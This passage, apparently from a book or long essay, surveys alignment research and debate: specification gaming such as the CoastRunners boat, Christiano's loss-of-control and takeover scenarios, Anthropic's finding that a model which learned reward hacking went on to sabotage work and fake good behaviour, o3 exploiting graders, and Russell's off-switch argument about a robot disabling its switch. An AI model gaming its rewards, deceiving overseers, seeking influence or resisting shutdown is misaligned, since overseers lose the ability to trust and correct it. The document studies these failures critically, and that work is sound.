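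## Alignment research that began from present failures

From 2015, several machine-learning researchers argued that the faults of existing systems and the misalignment Bostrom feared share some causes, so people can study both with programs they already have. They denied that preparing for superintelligence and repairing today's software are different jobs, an assumption behind Cegłowski's charge of distraction. They were proposing research projects, not replying to Domingos or Bundy, but their work bears on two premises behind the slogan: that worry about very capable AI is a distraction, and that more intelligence makes machines safer.

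The division they wanted to close was evident at the four symposia on AI that the White House held in the summer of 2016. In *Transcript*, Conn (2016) introduces an interview about AI safety by recalling how often researchers at the symposia insisted that talks should cover only short-term issues.

### Steinhardt's two questions

Jacob Steinhardt was a PhD student in machine learning when he wrote *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* in 2015. He concluded that AI deserves as much engineering care as a bridge, even in the short term. He also tentatively concluded that, in the long term, AI needs precautions that a bridge does not.

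He largely agreed with the critics about existing systems, writing that statistical models are opaque, fragile, hard to divide into parts and poorly understood. He cited a program for identifying names in text that was 92% accurate on one dataset but only 58% accurate on another that looked much the same. He thought researchers put far less effort into addressing such faults than into making systems more capable.

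For the second question he counted only harm to a large part of the world's population. He listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, sudden mass unemployment, systems too opaque for people to control, and "mis-optimization", in which a powerful machine pursues too narrow a goal. He thought each was unlikely but that the combined risk could be large. For example, five independent risks of 3% each give a 14% chance that at least one happens.

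Steinhardt's best argument resembles Bensinger's point about eyesight. A machine that has learned a false fact can detect that its predictions fail, but one that has learned the wrong values may never get evidence of the error. Steinhardt reached this conclusion while rejecting the strongest form of the orthogonality thesis, so refuting that thesis would not refute his argument.

He then proposed research that people could begin at once, including methods for learning values from human behaviour, proofs that a system meets its specification, and ways to make a machine's reasoning visible. He said much of it would also improve existing products. That is a good answer to the objection that long-term work wastes money, but it doesn't show that present failures and long-term risks have the same cause, since nothing was wrong with the goal of the program that lost track of names.

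### The cleaning robot

A year later, Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, were among the six researchers who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), the best-known agenda of this kind. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was at Google at the time. The paper is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, a post announcing the paper, Olah complained that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper says that people can discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, and grants that extreme scenarios had led to imprecise speculation. It also predicts that the same problems will matter more as AI improves.

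Its running example is an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

| Problem | What the robot might do | Source of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker | The objective leaves out the vase |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess | The objective has a loophole |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers | The designers can seldom afford to check what people want |
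| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket to see what happens | The robot learns by dangerous experiment |
| Distributional shift | Clean a factory floor as if it were an office | Training did not cover the new setting |

The last of these is brittleness, which was Bundy's complaint. The first two are forms of misalignment, which Amodei and colleagues say can lead to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

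Keeping the robot from breaking the vase is surprisingly difficult. The designers could penalise the robot for breaking it, but an office contains too many breakable things to list. They could penalise any change from the room's starting state, but then the robot would try to stop other people from changing anything. Comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing is better, but doing nothing would be a bad choice for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box. The designers could also penalise the robot's influence, measured by how many different outcomes it can choose between. But this measure would barely penalise control of a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes, because the button offers only two outcomes.

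These failed attempts are useful evidence that goals can be hard to state even for machines that are not highly intelligent, but they do not show that the difficulty grows with ability. The robot was fictional, and Amodei and colleagues expected, but did not show, that its problems would become more important.

### The boat race

In December 2016 a real program did something much like the paper's hypothetical example. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Amodei and Jack Clark, describes an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game, CoastRunners. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for completing it. OpenAI used the points as the reward, assuming that a high-scoring boat would race well.

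The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, timing its turns to hit each one as it came back. It repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored 20% more on average than human players without finishing the race.

A cleverer boat would not have helped, even though anyone watching would call this one stupid. Some invented figures show why. Suppose a good run round the course takes 100 seconds and earns 500 points. A circuit of the lagoon takes 10 seconds, and its three targets are worth 20 points each, so a skilful boat can earn 600 points there in the same time. A clumsier boat that misses one target in three would earn only 400 in the lagoon. If it can earn 450 on the course, it will race, and its makers will be pleased with it. The skilful boat goes wrong because it is good enough to score more in the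 lagoon than on the course, and an even better boat would just circle the lagoon more tightly.

A sceptic can fairly reply that the agent steering the boat had no concept of a race. OpenAI's proposed remedies would supply some of that missing knowledge. The agent could imitate human players, people could rate its attempts, or it could learn from many similar games that the goal of a race is to finish. OpenAI described this last option as inferring a "common sense" reward function, and common sense is what Davis and Marcus argued AI lacked. In each case, though, the knowledge has to change the agent's objective. If OpenAI had merely added the fact that people prefer boats to finish, the agent would still have earned more reward by staying in the lagoon.

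OpenAI also warned that a learned objective can be wrong. An agent might learn from racing games that leaving the road brings only a small penalty, and then apply that lesson where leaving the road is dangerous.

### Failures of ability and failures of goal

The boat example suggests a test for distinguishing two faults that the slogan conflates. The test is whether a machine with the same objective would still cause the harm if it knew everything relevant and always chose the best action for that objective. If the harm would disappear, the fault was in the machine's ability, but if it would remain or get worse, the fault was in its goal.

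The loan algorithm that nobody should have trusted in Brazil and the X-ray program that misses pneumonia in infants both fail because they lack ability, while the boat fails because it has the wrong goal. Calling all three "too stupid" suggests that more intelligence would fix them, which is wrong about the boat. It is also a mistake to call them all misaligned, since a better objective would not help the X-ray program.

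In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, DeepMind researchers Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of small test games around this distinction. Each game had a second score, hidden from the agent, that recorded whether the agent had behaved as its designers wanted. The researchers sorted the games into problems of robustness, which roughly concern the agent's ability, and problems of specification, which roughly concern its goal.

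Some failures involve both a gap in training and a wrong goal. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes systems whose skills carry over to new situations while their goals do not, even though the designers rewarded the right thing. Suppose OpenAI had rewarded its boat only for crossing the finishing line, and every training course had a red flag there. The boat might learn to head for red flags. It would race perfectly in training, then steer skilfully towards a red flag on a pier when given a new course. Its training did not cover the new course, just as the X-ray program's training did not cover infants, but the failure was in the boat's goal.

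Researchers in many laboratories had found cases like the lagoon, and in April 2018 Krakovna (2018) gathered them into one public list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*. Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective while defeating its purpose. She wanted examples that were "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". Two years later the list had about 60 entries, and *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) described several. A robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's underside, so it turned the block upside down. Another agent was learning to grasp an object while people judged it through a camera. It put its hand between the camera and the object, so it looked to them as if it was grasping the object.

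Krakovna and colleagues blamed the specification, not the learning algorithm. They said a better algorithm may find a loophole that a poorer one would miss, as with the two boats above. They admitted that they had no objective way to tell an unwelcome trick from a welcome surprise, such as the move that helped AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

The list shows that specification gaming occurs in many kinds of system, but not how common it is, because contributors sent in the cleverest tricks they knew. Nobody kept a similar list of ordinary failures, such as robots falling over.

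### Christiano's two scenarios

In March 2019, *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) returned to the extreme outcomes that the 2016 paper had set aside. Christiano thinks the usual picture, in which one malicious machine surprises its makers and overpowers everyone, is probably wrong. He describes two other ways to lose control, both starting from the ordinary training methods of the time.

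Christiano's first scenario, which he calls "going out with a whimper", begins with the gap between what people want and what they can measure. People want less crime, but police forces can more easily count reported crimes and ask citizens how safe they feel. Machine learning makes it much easier to improve such numbers because it can try a huge range of strategies. Eventually the strategies that work best are hiding police failures and suppressing complaints. People notice and choose better measures, which helps for a while. Then choosing measures becomes too complicated for them, and they hand that over as well, to systems that pursue measurable goals of their own. The same happens in companies and governments. People do get richer for some time, so they never agree on when things went wrong.

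The second scenario concerns AI systems that seek influence. Training tries out enormous numbers of policies, or ways of behaving, and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence for its own sake would also score well, because systems gain responsibility by performing well. If people then favour systems that seem nice, they reward the appearance of niceness, even when it is false. The influence-seeking systems do useful work for years. Once society depends on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed together, they have less reason to cooperate. A war or a serious cyberattack sets off a chain of failures, and these systems remain afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in a comment that this closely follows Bostrom's treacherous turn.

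Christiano did not know how often training would produce policies that seek influence. They might be common, because many different goals give a machine a reason to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes a policy gradually, so the machine might learn to behave decently before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

Neither scenario fits the claim that AI is "too stupid, not too smart". In the first, people hand over control piece by piece, as Dennett feared, but the machines are very good at their jobs and better ones would make matters worse. "Too smart" is not quite right either, because no machine needs to plot against anyone. In the second, the machines are clever enough to pass every test, but the disaster begins with a series of breakdowns among what Christiano calls "potentially brittle machines", which people have come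 to rely on too much. This scenario combines the kind of breakdown that worried Bundy with the motive Bostrom described.

Carl Shulman, who shared Christiano's worries, complained that Christiano's wording had misled readers, including a journalist at *Vox*, into thinking that no armed takeover occurs in his scenario. Christiano agreed that he had not made the end state clear. Shulman also doubted that a partial loss of control could last. He argued that if people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to undo things like Facebook's pursuit of clicks, and if they had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly everything else. Christiano thought people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

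Another commenter, Donald Hobson, argued that people would notice when a system that learns by trial and error was pursuing the wrong goal. A program told to reduce crime might first make the crime-report form longer, and people would quickly see what it was doing. He expected the remaining differences between its goal and theirs to be fairly minor. Christiano anticipated part of this argument in his post, suggesting that people who correct every small failure may never see a medium-sized one and so may be unprepared for a large one. That is possible, but it means that a long run of successful corrections could fit Christiano's theory as well as Hobson's.

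### One word for different faults

By 2019 the case for treating the two sets of problems together had spread beyond computer science. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the division into two camps a mistake. They argued that people who worry about the long term should care about present issues because today's policies, research directions and collaborations could strongly affect later outcomes. They also argued that people who work on privacy or biased algorithms could use the long-term camp's forecasts.

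This connection depends on institutions. A rule that gives inspectors access to a hospital's software may one day give them access to a far more powerful system, whether or not the two systems fail in the same way. The research agendas proposed to learn about future systems by studying present ones, so they needed the two to fail in similar ways.

The critics' best objection is that failures described by the same word may have different causes. The definition of "accident" used by Amodei and colleagues covers both a robot that puts a mop in a socket and a machine that turns the world into paper clips, but studying the first may reveal little about the second. Many AI failures are plain errors, in which the program misread something or guessed. An advocate who counts them all as early cases of misalignment is using evidence that supports Bundy's argument instead.

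Since 2016, at least one problem has carried over to a very different system, which counts against the critics' objection that future machines may be too different for present solutions to fit. The boat agent and OpenAI's language model o3 have little in common as programs, yet in METR's tests o3 also exploited the scoring system instead of doing its task. Developers had trained both with rewards, and the problem came with that method. It is harder to say whether the solutions carry over as well.

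### Larger networks and flawed rewards

If failures of goal differ from plain errors, a more capable machine with the same flawed objective should sometimes do worse by its designers' standards. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in four simulations: road traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin treatment and an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed "proxy" rewards, trained agents of different sizes on them, and scored each agent by the true reward its designers cared about.

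In one traffic simulation, the designers want short journeys but reward high average speed. A small network lets its car join the motorway from a slip road, which slows the other drivers a little. A larger network stops the car on the slip road permanently. For example, if 19 cars are already on the motorway and the twentieth joins, all 20 might travel at 28 metres per second. If it stays on the slip road, the other 19 might travel at 30, which gives an average of 28.5 across all 20 cars. Stopping the car therefore earns a higher reward, even though it never completes its journey.

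The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it fell suddenly at the network size where the agent learned a different strategy, so someone who had watched the smaller agents improve would have had little warning. In some cases, Pan and colleagues also varied the training length, the precision of the agent's control and the quality of its information, and usually found that increasing these lowered the true reward too.

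In one of the other four cases, the reward in the Atari game was for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points in the game, which was the true reward. So a more capable system with a flawed objective does not always do more harm.

The study is old, and its agents were tiny by present standards. Pan and colleagues also chose the flaws themselves, so "five out of nine" does not measure how often real products go wrong. One of the five is debatable because many voters might have preferred the policy that was counted as misaligned. In the COVID simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counted as misaligned because the true reward includes the political damage of restricting people before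 they can see many infections.

Still, the results refute the general claim that more intelligence makes a system safer. They come from the sort of narrow program that Bundy had in mind and don't depend on assumptions about superintelligence.

### Cheating that spreads

Pan and colleagues showed that a bad objective can spoil the task an agent is doing, but the advocates fear more that a machine will become untrustworthy in general. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied one way the first problem might lead to the second, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a language model some ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those tricks earned rewards. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to sabotage work and fake good behaviour, although nobody had rewarded it for either.

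This is the best evidence against the objection about vocabulary, since a fault like the boat's led to quite different misconduct. But when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it kept cheating and showed much less of the other misconduct. The spread seems to have depended on how the model understood its cheating. The program steering the boat had no such understanding, so the early examples may reveal less about language models than their frequent use suggests. The researchers had also given the model knowledge of the tricks, which made the cheating easier to start.

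### Consistent errors and random ones

In a comment under Christiano's post, a user called avturchin supported the critics with a new argument. Avturchin argued that learning systems fail at random or drift slowly towards a bad measure, unlike the paper-clip machine, and that a future language model's answers would be too noisy for it to stick to a wrong policy forever. Another user replied that such a model would be "safe only because it's weak".

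Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this into a measurement. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times, in most of their tests, and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. A machine that steadily pursues the wrong goal should show mostly bias, while one that makes inconsistent mistakes should show mostly variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It runs from 0, when every error is the same, to 1, when the errors have no consistent direction. They cite earlier papers on such decompositions, including one by Domingos.

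Suppose the right dose of a drug is 100 mg. An older program recommends 104 mg half the time and 116 mg the other half. A newer one recommends 98 mg or 106 mg equally often.

| Program | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 110 mg | 100 | 36 | 136 | 26% |
| Newer | 102 mg | 4 | 16 | 20 | 80% |

The newer program is better in every way, and its answers vary less. Its incoherence has tripled only because its bias fell faster than its variance. Better models can therefore be reported as "more incoherent" even when they do less random damage than their predecessors.

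For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a probability-based version of this formula. For programming tasks, they recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed. They studied Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

The clearest result is that the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their errors became. Harder questions take longer, which might explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared short and long attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones but considerably more incoherent.

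Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, the random share of error stayed level or rose as the models grew, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment with small networks trained to imitate a mathematical optimiser, random error came to make up most of the total error as the networks grew.

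Hägele and colleagues conclude that AI may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This supports the critics' concern, because a capable but erratic machine with too much authority is close to what Dennett and Bundy described. It does not support their remedy, because the same results suggest that larger models alone will not eliminate erratic behaviour on hard tasks. They argue that research on reward hacking and badly specified goals becomes relatively more important.

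Averaging reduces random errors. With four independent answers, the variance falls to a quarter, so the newer program's error would fall from 20 to 8, and the older one's only from 136 to 109. Hägele and colleagues likewise found that combining several answers made models less incoherent. A hospital can average doses this way, but the method doesn't work for actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a patient's records.

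However, bias and variance do not correspond neatly to goal and ability. An X-ray program that misses pneumonia in every infant has a large bias even though its objective is good. A model that rigs the automatic tests on a programming task passes them, so no error is measured. The boat made the same mistake every time if judged on finishing the race, but hardly any mistake if judged on its score. A machine waiting to make a treacherous turn would give steady and correct answers until it turned. The models also date from 2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since.

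The random share of failures also matters less for a catastrophe than for everyday reliability. If 1,000 automated systems each fail independently 1% of the time, about ten will be out of order at once, and the chance that all fail together is practically zero. But if the 1,000 are copies of one model with the same consistent flaw, a single event can make them all fail at once. Christiano's second scenario begins this way.

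## Russell's answer in Human Compatible

The boat, the upside-down Lego block and the imaginary cleaning robot were all cases of a faulty objective, and researchers proposed ways to improve it. Stuart Russell thought the mistake was building machines around a fixed objective at all. *Human Compatible*, published in October 2019, makes that case to general readers, answers the sceptics and proposes a different kind of machine.

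### The standard model

Russell says that AI has, from the start, defined a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. Machines have no objectives of their own, so people supply them. "We build optimizing machines," he writes, "we feed objectives into them, and off they go." He calls this the standard model and finds it in other fields too. Control engineers design systems that minimise a cost and statisticians fit models that minimise a loss, and in both fields somebody has to choose the cost or loss beforehand.

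His argument against the standard model has four steps:

1. A machine of this kind pursues the objective people give it and nothing else.
2. People cannot write down everything they care about.
3. Even simple machines have already done great harm because their objectives left something out.
4. A more capable machine pursues the same incomplete objective more effectively, and can also stop people from correcting it.

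He illustrates the second step with the colour of the sky. A robot managing the climate may know that people care about sea level, temperature and rainfall, but not that they like the sky as it is, because nobody thinks to mention it. If turning the sky orange would slightly improve those other measures, the robot will do it.

In *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), a recorded conversation from the Future of Life Institute, Russell added that such a machine typically sets whatever its objective omits to an extreme value. Suppose a city gives a program 100 million pounds to divide between roads and parks, and scores it only on journey times. Spending on parks doesn't improve the score, so a program that can search every possible budget will close the parks, while a weaker one that can only adjust last year's budget by a tenth will trim their funding.

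In the fourth step, Russell disagrees with people who expect intelligence to bring safety. He writes that the standard model "worked well when the machines were stupid" because people who had chosen a bad objective could usually switch the machine off, correct it and try again. In a 2020 interview with the Carnegie Council, he said that a chess program never thinks of bribing the referee or hypnotising its opponent because it is "too stupid". A smarter program, he argued, would think of ways to win other than moving the pieces.

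Russell used the slogan's words there to make the opposite point, that stupidity keeps the chess program harmless, though he was not answering the slogan itself. He added that "the smarter the machine, the worse the outcome" when its objective is wrong. That is too strong as a general law, since Pan and colleagues later found that more capable networks do not always do worse under a flawed reward.

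### Clicks

The third step rests mainly on social media. Russell describes algorithms designed to maximise clicks by choosing what people see. He says that making users more predictable works better than learning what they like. People with extreme political views are easier to predict, so the algorithm gets more clicks by making people extreme. Russell says the consequences of these "few lines of code" include a revival of fascism, the breakdown of the social contract behind democracy, and possibly the end of NATO and the European Union.

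As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a site shows a woman ten items a day for 100 days. With her current tastes, she clicks on five a day, for a total of 500 clicks. Items that push her towards an extreme get only three clicks a day for the first 20 days but eight a day after that, for a total of 60 + 640 = 700. An algorithm judged on total clicks over the 100 days therefore does better by changing her tastes.

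An algorithm that counts only today's clicks will choose five clicks over three every day, so it never starts to change her. The example therefore depends on whether the algorithms also counted future clicks, which Russell does not say in his main text. An algorithm that ignores future clicks might still change her by accident, if the item she is most likely to click on each day is slightly more extreme than the previous day's.

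Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, published on his blog Slate Star Codex in January 2020, praises Russell for making the danger of superintelligence sound normal. But the book's political claims worried Alexander, who thought Russell had made the danger sound normal partly by leaning on popular fears about present AI, such as faked videos, biased algorithms and online radicalisation, that the evidence did not support well. He cited a study in which social media use did not increase support for right-wing populism, and recent studies in which YouTube's recommendations did not tend to radicalise viewers and may have done the reverse.

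Discussing these studies, Alexander warned that correlations are poor evidence and noted the complaint that YouTube's earlier algorithms, which the researchers had not examined, were much worse. He also said that a careful reader would find most of the necessary qualifications in Russell's text. But he worried that if people who warn about superintelligence fall for every lesser panic about AI, no one will believe them when it matters. He acknowledged the irony of asking people who predict world-ending robots not to exaggerate about YouTube, but answered that data can refute claims about the present and not scenarios about the distant future.

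Even if the algorithms had radicalised nobody, clicks would still have been a bad objective, and Facebook gave them up for that reason, as its own Yann LeCun told Russell. The first two steps of the argument would stand, because smaller and better-documented cases such as the boat can support them. But Russell would lose his evidence that a simple machine with a bad objective had already damaged whole countries, which is much of what makes the argument persuasive.

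The studies Alexander had were too weak to settle this. People with extreme views may look for extreme videos themselves, so a convincing test would assign people to different feeds at random and follow them for months. In the June 2020 conversation, Russell repeated that these algorithms "learn to manipulate our brains" and mentioned no studies.

Even if Russell is right about the harm, his example also supports the sceptics. By his own account, the algorithm is not particularly intelligent and does not know that human beings exist, yet companies let it decide what billions of people read. It would be an example of what Dennett had warned about, a clueless machine with too much authority. Russell differs from Dennett about the remedy. An algorithm that understood people better would be better at changing them, as long as its designers still rewarded it for clicks.

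### "The Not-So-Great AI Debate"

Chapter 6 of the book reviews objections Russell had met in articles and at conferences. He writes that he has yet to see a reasonable objection to the view that badly designed superintelligent machines would be a serious risk. He begins with remarks so weak that he withholds their authors' names, such as the argument that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world.

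Russell's reply to the writer Kevin Kelly is more useful because it also applies to Bundy. Kelly had argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, even for strings of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, nobody could call people smarter than chimpanzees, but chimpanzees survive only because people allow it. A machine can therefore be dangerous without surpassing people on every dimension. Bundy could still say that no machine was close to surpassing people on the dimensions that matter.

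Andrew Ng, a leading expert on machine learning, had said that fearing AI was "like worrying about overpopulation on Mars". Russell replies that preparations take time, which was also MIRI's reply to Cegłowski. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, he argues, nobody would wait until 2068 to work on it. He also thinks Ng's comparison is misleading, because nobody is trying to crowd Mars, whereas companies and governments spend huge sums on making AI more capable. He considers a better comparison to be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe. Russell adds that Mars can support nobody, so even one person would overpopulate it, which is why people who plan to go there are already developing life-support systems.

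The asteroid comparison favours Russell's argument, since astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and nobody could do that for AI. NASA's asteroid programme is a closer comparison because it works on defences even though no known asteroid poses a significant risk in the next 100 years. Astronomers have yet to find about 74% of the near-Earth objects more than 460 feet across.

The life-support example partly supports Ng. Nobody had to warn engineers about air, because a mission without it would obviously fail, and Ng could say that AI engineers will attend to safety for the same reason. Russell's argument depends on a danger that engineers can overlook while the product appears to work. A feed that earns plenty of clicks would be such a danger if it has the effects he describes.

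The chapter also discusses people who deny that superhuman AI is possible. A 2016 Stanford report on the future of AI said that superhuman robots were probably not "even possible". Russell compares this to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He is right that the report gave no argument. But he attributes its claim to tribalism, the instinct to defend one's own side, even though a few pages later he complains that Etzioni and others attack people who warn about AI instead of answering them.

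### What the chapter leaves out

Russell says that some people deflect the issue by claiming that "there are more important things to focus on than the end of civilization". That sounds like the charge of distraction, though Cegłowski would be unlikely to word it that way. The chapter's "Whataboutery" section, where one would expect the answer, instead deals with people who respond to any mention of risk by asking about AI's benefits, as Etzioni and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had done.

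Russell answers them well. He argues that without benefits, nobody would invest in AI and there would be no danger to discuss, and that if people ignore the risks, they may lose the benefits too. He says that after the Chernobyl disaster, the world opened nuclear plants at about a tenth of the previous rate. But this doesn't help anyone decide whether to spend the next million dollars on the risks of superintelligence or on auditing hiring software.

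Kanta Dihal, who studied stories about AI at Cambridge, reviewed the book for *Physics Today* in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (2020). She praised its treatment of present ethical problems but wished Russell had considered whether superintelligence deserves so much attention when existing AI already causes enough trouble. She thought global warming and world war were much more likely than superintelligence to ruin the next generation's lives, and that only a few people should work on superintelligence. She did not estimate these risks, so how to divide attention among them remained an open question.

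The main text of *Human Compatible* never mentions the "too stupid" slogan, or Domingos, Bundy, Dennett or Mullainathan. It comes closest when it quotes *Popular Science*, which reported that real AI researchers struggle with "making systems that work at all, much less work too well". Russell replies that all four researchers the magazine interviewed had told it that the long-term safety of AI was important. He also objects to arguments that tell outsiders to leave the matter to experts. He does not discuss the suggestion that getting machines to work is the real difficulty.

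In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues against two premises behind the slogan: that intelligence brings safety and that distant dangers can wait. He does not answer Kleinberg and Mullainathan's question of which danger should take priority.

The last part of the chapter is about quick solutions, such as simply switching a dangerous machine off. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an extract from Russell's book in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, says this is no easier than beating the Go program AlphaGo by "just putting stones on the right squares".

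Russell is more favourable to the idea of an Oracle, a machine that answers questions but cannot act. At a 2018 workshop, his research centre asked what people would do if they knew that superintelligence would arrive within ten years. He said he would persuade developers to postpone general-purpose agents and build an Oracle instead. Developers have since pursued general-purpose agents, and OpenAI now gives its agents whole research tasks.

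### Brooks, Leslie and the meaning of "smart"

The roboticist Rodney Brooks raised the objection most relevant to whether intelligence makes AI safe. Russell quotes him as saying that no program could be smart enough to "subvert human society" to achieve the goals people had set it "without understanding the ways in which it was causing problems" for them.

Russell replies that such a program is not only possible but inevitable, given the way Brooks describes the case. If the best plan for achieving people's goals causes problems for those people, the goals must have left out something the people value. The machine may know about the problems, but they are "none of its concern" because its goals do not mention them.

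Brooks and Russell disagree less than this suggests. Brooks said that a program could not subvert society without understanding the harm it was doing. Russell accepts that the program may well understand the harm, so he has not described a counterexample. He refutes Brooks's unstated assumption that a program that understood the harm would stop. Brooks's remark is reassuring only if that assumption holds, so Russell was right to attack it, as Bensinger had been when he separated understanding morality from adopting it.

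Russell's answer assumes that the machine has a fixed objective. He says the machine will ignore the problems "by definition", because in the standard model a machine pursues only the objective people wrote down. Brooks invited this assumption by speaking of goals that people set. But people who give an assistant a goal expect it to interpret that goal using everything else it knows about them. Russell's argument does not apply to a machine that interprets instructions this way, which is the kind of machine he wants people to build.

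The disagreement is about which kind of machine people will build, which no definition can settle. Language models don't fit neatly into either kind. Their developers don't list goals for them, and the models interpret most requests sensibly. But developers train them with rewards, and Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of OpenAI's o3 favored the grader more often than the users.

David Leslie made a related complaint in a hostile review of the book for *Nature*, which amounted to calling Russell's imaginary machines stupid. He called Russell's account of intelligence "dizzyingly inconsistent" and said that it reduced intelligence to choosing efficient means to an end. He wrote that "one struggles to identify any intelligence" in the examples, which include a household robot that roasts the cat to feed a hungry child and a system that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for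 cancer quickly.

Russell's argument does not depend on the word "intelligent". In the Future of Life Institute conversation, he proposed dropping it and spoke of a "superoptimizer" instead. A superoptimizer with the wrong goal would still do harm, such as roasting the cat.

Leslie's complaint shows how much the argument depends on its definition of intelligence. If "intelligent" only means good at achieving objectives, a more intelligent machine will obviously be better at achieving a bad one. It is less obvious that a machine could master medicine without learning what medicine is for and being guided by that purpose. Mitchell raised a similar doubt in an opinion article.

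Russell agrees that a machine would seem stupid if it changed the colour of the sky and ignored everyone's dismay. He thinks this is because people care about what others want and know that they don't fully understand it. Brooks and Pinker expect any intelligent machine to share these traits, but Russell thinks engineers would have to build them in.

### The off-switch calculation

Russell proposes a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. The machine is uncertain at first what those preferences are, and it treats people's behaviour as evidence about them. He uses a small calculation to show why such a machine would let people switch it off.

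Robbie, a robot, can book an expensive hotel for Harriet, his owner. He does not know how much she would like it at that price. As far as he can tell, its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. He has three options:

- He can book it now. The average of −40 and +60 is +10, so this is worth +10.
- He can switch himself off, which is worth 0.
- He can explain the plan and wait while Harriet either approves it or switches him off.

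If he waits, there is a 40% chance that the hotel is worth less than nothing to her. She then switches him off, and the result is 0. There is a 60% chance that it is worth something between 0 and +60, with an average of +30, and she lets him go ahead. Waiting is therefore worth

0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = +18

Waiting beats booking at once by 8 points, entirely because Harriet can prevent a bad booking. There is a 40% chance that the booking would be bad, and a bad booking would be worth −20 points to her on average.

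If Robbie is instead certain the hotel is worth +10, he can learn nothing from Harriet's decision and expects to lose 10 points if she switches him off, so he has a reason to disable the switch. Russell says the first result holds in general, so Robbie will always prefer to let Harriet decide unless he is completely certain of doing what she would have done herself.

The calculation assumes that Robbie wants only what Harriet wants, that she knows what that is, that she never makes a mistake and that asking her costs nothing. Russell relaxes the last two. If an interruption costs Harriet more than 8 points, Robbie should book without asking. Mistakes matter more. If Harriet gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whatever the hotel is worth, the value of waiting becomes

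18 × (1 − *e*) − 8 × *e* = 18 − 26*e*

This falls below +10 when *e* is more than about 31%. Russell welcomes this effect, because a self-driving car should not let a naughty two-year-old switch it off on the motorway. But a superintelligent machine might have good reason to believe that adults are wrong more than 31% of the time about plans they barely understand. Its reason to defer to them weakens as the gap between its abilities and theirs grows.

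Robbie can also become certain of something false. In another of Russell's examples, Harriet values paper clips at 12 cents, but Robbie starts out believing the value must lie between 25 and 75 cents. The more he watches her, the surer he becomes that it is 25 cents, and he ends up behaving like a machine with a fixed and wrong objective. Russell's solution is a machine that rules out no possible preference in advance, including preferences about things nobody has thought of. He knew of no working example of such a machine.

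This brings back the difficulty in the second step of his argument, because people who cannot list everything they care about when they write an objective cannot list it when they write down the possibilities either. Slate Star Codex pointed out the opposite danger, that a robot considering every possibility might learn only how much Harriet values paper clips at 12:08 a.m. on 14 January while standing in her bedroom.

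Methods other than uncertainty may also keep an off switch working. The logician Moshe Vardi suggested that the machine's goal include a ban on disabling the switch. Russell replies that the machine could obey the ban and still surround the switch with a moat full of piranhas. Designers could also reward a machine for being switched off, but it would then have a reason to misbehave until somebody switched it off.

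### Two kinds of ignorance

Bundy had also wanted machines to recognise their limits, but he meant the limits of their competence. In Russell's terms, that is uncertainty about P, the estimate of what will happen, whereas Robbie is uncertain about U, the value of each result to Harriet. A program that was appropriately uncertain about what doctors want could still misread an infant's X-ray with complete confidence, and a boat with an accurate estimate of its own abilities would still circle the lagoon.

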